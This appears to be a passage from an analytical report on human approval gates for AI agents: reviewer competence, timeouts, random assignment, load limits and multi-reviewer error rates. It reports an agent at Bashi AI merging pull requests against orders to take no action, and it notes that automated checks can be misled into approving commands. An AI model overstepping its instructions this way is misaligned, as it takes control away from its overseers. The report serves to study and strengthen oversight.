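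Requiring reviewers to take a high minimum number of tests can stop useful work for months, and a manager with a deadline will want to lower the minimum. The minimum also doesn't protect against misclassification, because a gate that labels a risky action as safe won't require a qualified reviewer.

People can manipulate both reviewers and routers. OpenAI reports that testing found cases in which its automated check could be misled into approving commands. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends using fixed rules to make the final decision on an action's risk, with a language model's assessment as optional input. Fixed rules are harder to manipulate, but someone has to write and update them, and they will miss dangers that nobody anticipated.

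Blocking an action by default when its review request times out prevents the system from treating silence as approval. tianpan.co (2026), a software blog, gives the example of a customer refund. A customer whose refund is blocked is disappointed but can contact a person. If the system instead approves refunds whenever nobody answers, it can repeat an irreversible mistake many times.

Blocking also causes delays, and it isn't always safe. An agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if the move had finished. The organisation therefore has to decide in advance what happens when each kind of action is blocked, such as restoring the last working copy.

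An action that is safe enough to go ahead when nobody answers the approval request probably didn't need approval. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has a separate tier for medium-risk actions, which go ahead while an operator is notified. That seems more honest than requesting approval and then going ahead if the request times out.

### Making one person responsible

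Meta's third trial suggests that naming one person gets a faster answer than asking a team, but everything waits if that person is away. A named deputy helps, provided the deputy also meets the minimum competence. Otherwise, an unqualified person reviews risky actions whenever the first reviewer is away.

The gate also has to check that a person gave the verdict. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and allowing only people to approve changes or alter the approval rules. On the code-hosting service GitHub, an account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews, so separate accounts aren't enough. The approval rule must count only approvals from a list of people.

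An approval can also lose its conditions before it reaches the gate. In October, an engineer at Bashi AI approved two agent-written changes on the condition that someone fix a faulty figure. The software recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix. A reviewer who has a condition should block the action until someone meets it.

Written instructions to agents are a weak substitute for controls in the software. In August, an agent at Bashi AI merged two pull requests despite orders to do research and take no action. Of 45 standing corrections the company later wrote for its agents, software fully enforced three and partly enforced seven, while the other 35 were only text.

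Requiring a second person to approve changes probably slows work down, but the size of the delay is unclear. At Bashi AI, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours after the team began working under this rule. The company also changed its testing and merging during that period and had a week with a large backlog, so the rule may account for only part of the increase.

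### What a second reviewer adds

In the earlier example, two reviewers like Dana each miss 20% of dangerous actions. If either can block an action and their errors are independent, the pair misses only 4%.

Now suppose that 10% of dangerous actions fool everyone, perhaps because the agent's summary leaves out the dangerous part. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, which means missing one in nine of the remaining actions. If a share *s* of dangerous actions fools everyone and each reviewer independently misses a share *u* of the rest, then *n* reviewers together miss

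*s* + (1 − *s*)*u*ⁿ.

| Reviewers | Misses, independent errors | Misses, some shared errors | False alarms, independent errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 14.3% |

When reviewers share errors, the third catches only one more of every hundred dangerous actions, while false alarms keep rising. Misses never fall below 10%, however many reviewers the organisation adds. Showing one reviewer the raw command instead of the summary would help more than adding a third who reads the same summary.

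Reviewers who use the same AI tools can make the same errors. One of the two engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review before the engineer checked their findings. Someone working this way may well catch a false finding but is less likely to notice a problem the agents missed. If two engineers work this way with the same review agent, their approvals could be much less independent than they appear.

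A second reviewer may also make the first less careful, as the bystander effect would predict. If each reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to about 55% because they rely on the other, the pair catches no more than one careful reviewer would alone. To reduce this risk, the gate could hide whether an action has a second reviewer, and seeded tests could show whether people do worse on actions they know they share.

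### Choosing at random and limiting the load

Assigning reviewers at random prevents the party under review from picking a favourite. In 2020, Steven Jecmen and colleagues developed a random assignment method for academic peer review, to make it harder for dishonest reviewers to get the papers they wanted. The organiser sets a maximum probability for each pairing of reviewer and paper, and the software finds the random assignment with the best expected match within those limits. On data from past conferences, the method kept more than 90% of the best possible match score while limiting the chance of any pairing to 50%.

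Choosing reviewers at random lowers an approval gate's catch rate more when their skills differ more. Suppose three qualified people catch 90%, 80% and 70% of some kind of dangerous action. Always choosing the best gives a catch rate of 90%. Choosing among all three at random, as Meta did with its top candidates, gives 80%. If each person could take at most 50% of the reviews, the gate would choose at random between the best two and catch 85%. Random choice also spreads the work, and it works best among people who have already met a minimum competence and have similar catch rates.

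Load limits deal with the case where the right reviewer is busy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, pairs its limits with measures of whether they are working, including the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each request and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. If an organisation sets the limit too high, the share of planted errors caught may be the only measure that shows it, because a reviewer who approves everything unread keeps the queue short.

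The framework also suggests a way to estimate how much a heavy workload reduces reviewers' accuracy. Specialists re-examine some past actions with plenty of time and information to establish the right answers. The organisation then mixes those actions into the normal stream of requests and compares reviewers' verdicts with the specialists'. This takes specialists away from live work, and the framework reports no results from trying it. A load limit will hold only if someone has the authority to slow the agents down.

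Harm can also come from, in the framework's words, "many individually reasonable actions", as with the copied customer list. A limit on a total, such as daily record exports by an agent, could send the whole series to a person even when each export looks harmless. It would also interrupt some legitimate large exports.

### When nobody can judge the action

Suppose an agent proposes to change how a company encrypts its customer records, and nobody on the staff understands cryptography. Neither a better router nor an assignment method that protects the worst-served case can help, because every possible reviewer is unqualified. If the company can't find an outside specialist in time, it can refuse the action, break it into parts that people can check, or give a reviewer help from AI.

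Refusing the action is the simplest choice and keeps an unqualified person from approving something irreversible. But refusing is only as safe as leaving things as they are. If the current encryption has a known flaw, the records stay exposed while the company waits. A company that refuses everything its staff can't judge also limits its agents to work its staff already understand, and the staff may start looking for ways around the approval process.

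Breaking the change into parts lets each person review the part they understand. One person can check that a complete backup exists, another that the new program reads the old records correctly, and a third that only the right people can access the keys. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 14% of the proposed rules involved keeping AI-written changes small and focused, for instance by submitting them in stages.

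The objection to reviewing a plan in parts is that the danger may lie in how the parts fit together. If reviewers catch 90% of the dangers visible in a single part, but 30% of all dangers appear only in the combination, they catch 63% overall. Checking more parts also produces more false alarms. With ten parts and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, reviewers would wrongly stop a safe plan about 40% of the time. And if the agent divides up the work, it determines what each reviewer sees. Someone else should choose the parts, and someone should still review the whole plan, as happened with the redesign at Bashi AI.

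AI help may be the most promising of the three, but a reviewer who doesn't understand the action can either follow the AI's advice every time, which leaves the decision to the AI, or override it more or less at random. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its trial. Reversing one in ten of its verdicts at random would have lowered that to about 81%.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes this further and proposes that agents replace humans in approving code, based on test results, security scans and a record of the agents' reasoning. For actions that the available people can't judge, this could well be better than approval by an unqualified human, given how far Anthropic's check outperformed the paid testers.

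But Anthropic's trial used clearly dangerous commands, so Anthropic knew the right answers. If nobody at an organisation can judge an action, nobody there can write seeded tests for it either, so the organisation can't measure on its own how often the checking model is wrong. It could buy test cases from specialists or use flaws that experts have found in other companies' systems, though these may not resemble the next action. If the checking model is similar to the agent that proposed the action, both may also make the same mistake.

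AI is more useful to an unqualified reviewer when it produces evidence that the reviewer can check. Both engineers at Bashi AI said that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code. One ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated system had recorded a pass. In the encryption example, an AI tool could write a program that encrypts and decrypts a copy of the records and lists any that come back different. Someone who knows no cryptography could use that list to check whether the company might lose data, but not whether an attacker could break the encryption.

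The choice should depend mostly on whether the company can undo the action. If it can keep the old records and switch back, it could try the new encryption on a small set of made-up records, with AI-written tests and a person watching for errors. It should not delete the old copy or use the new encryption on real customer data until someone who understands cryptography has reviewed the new encryption.
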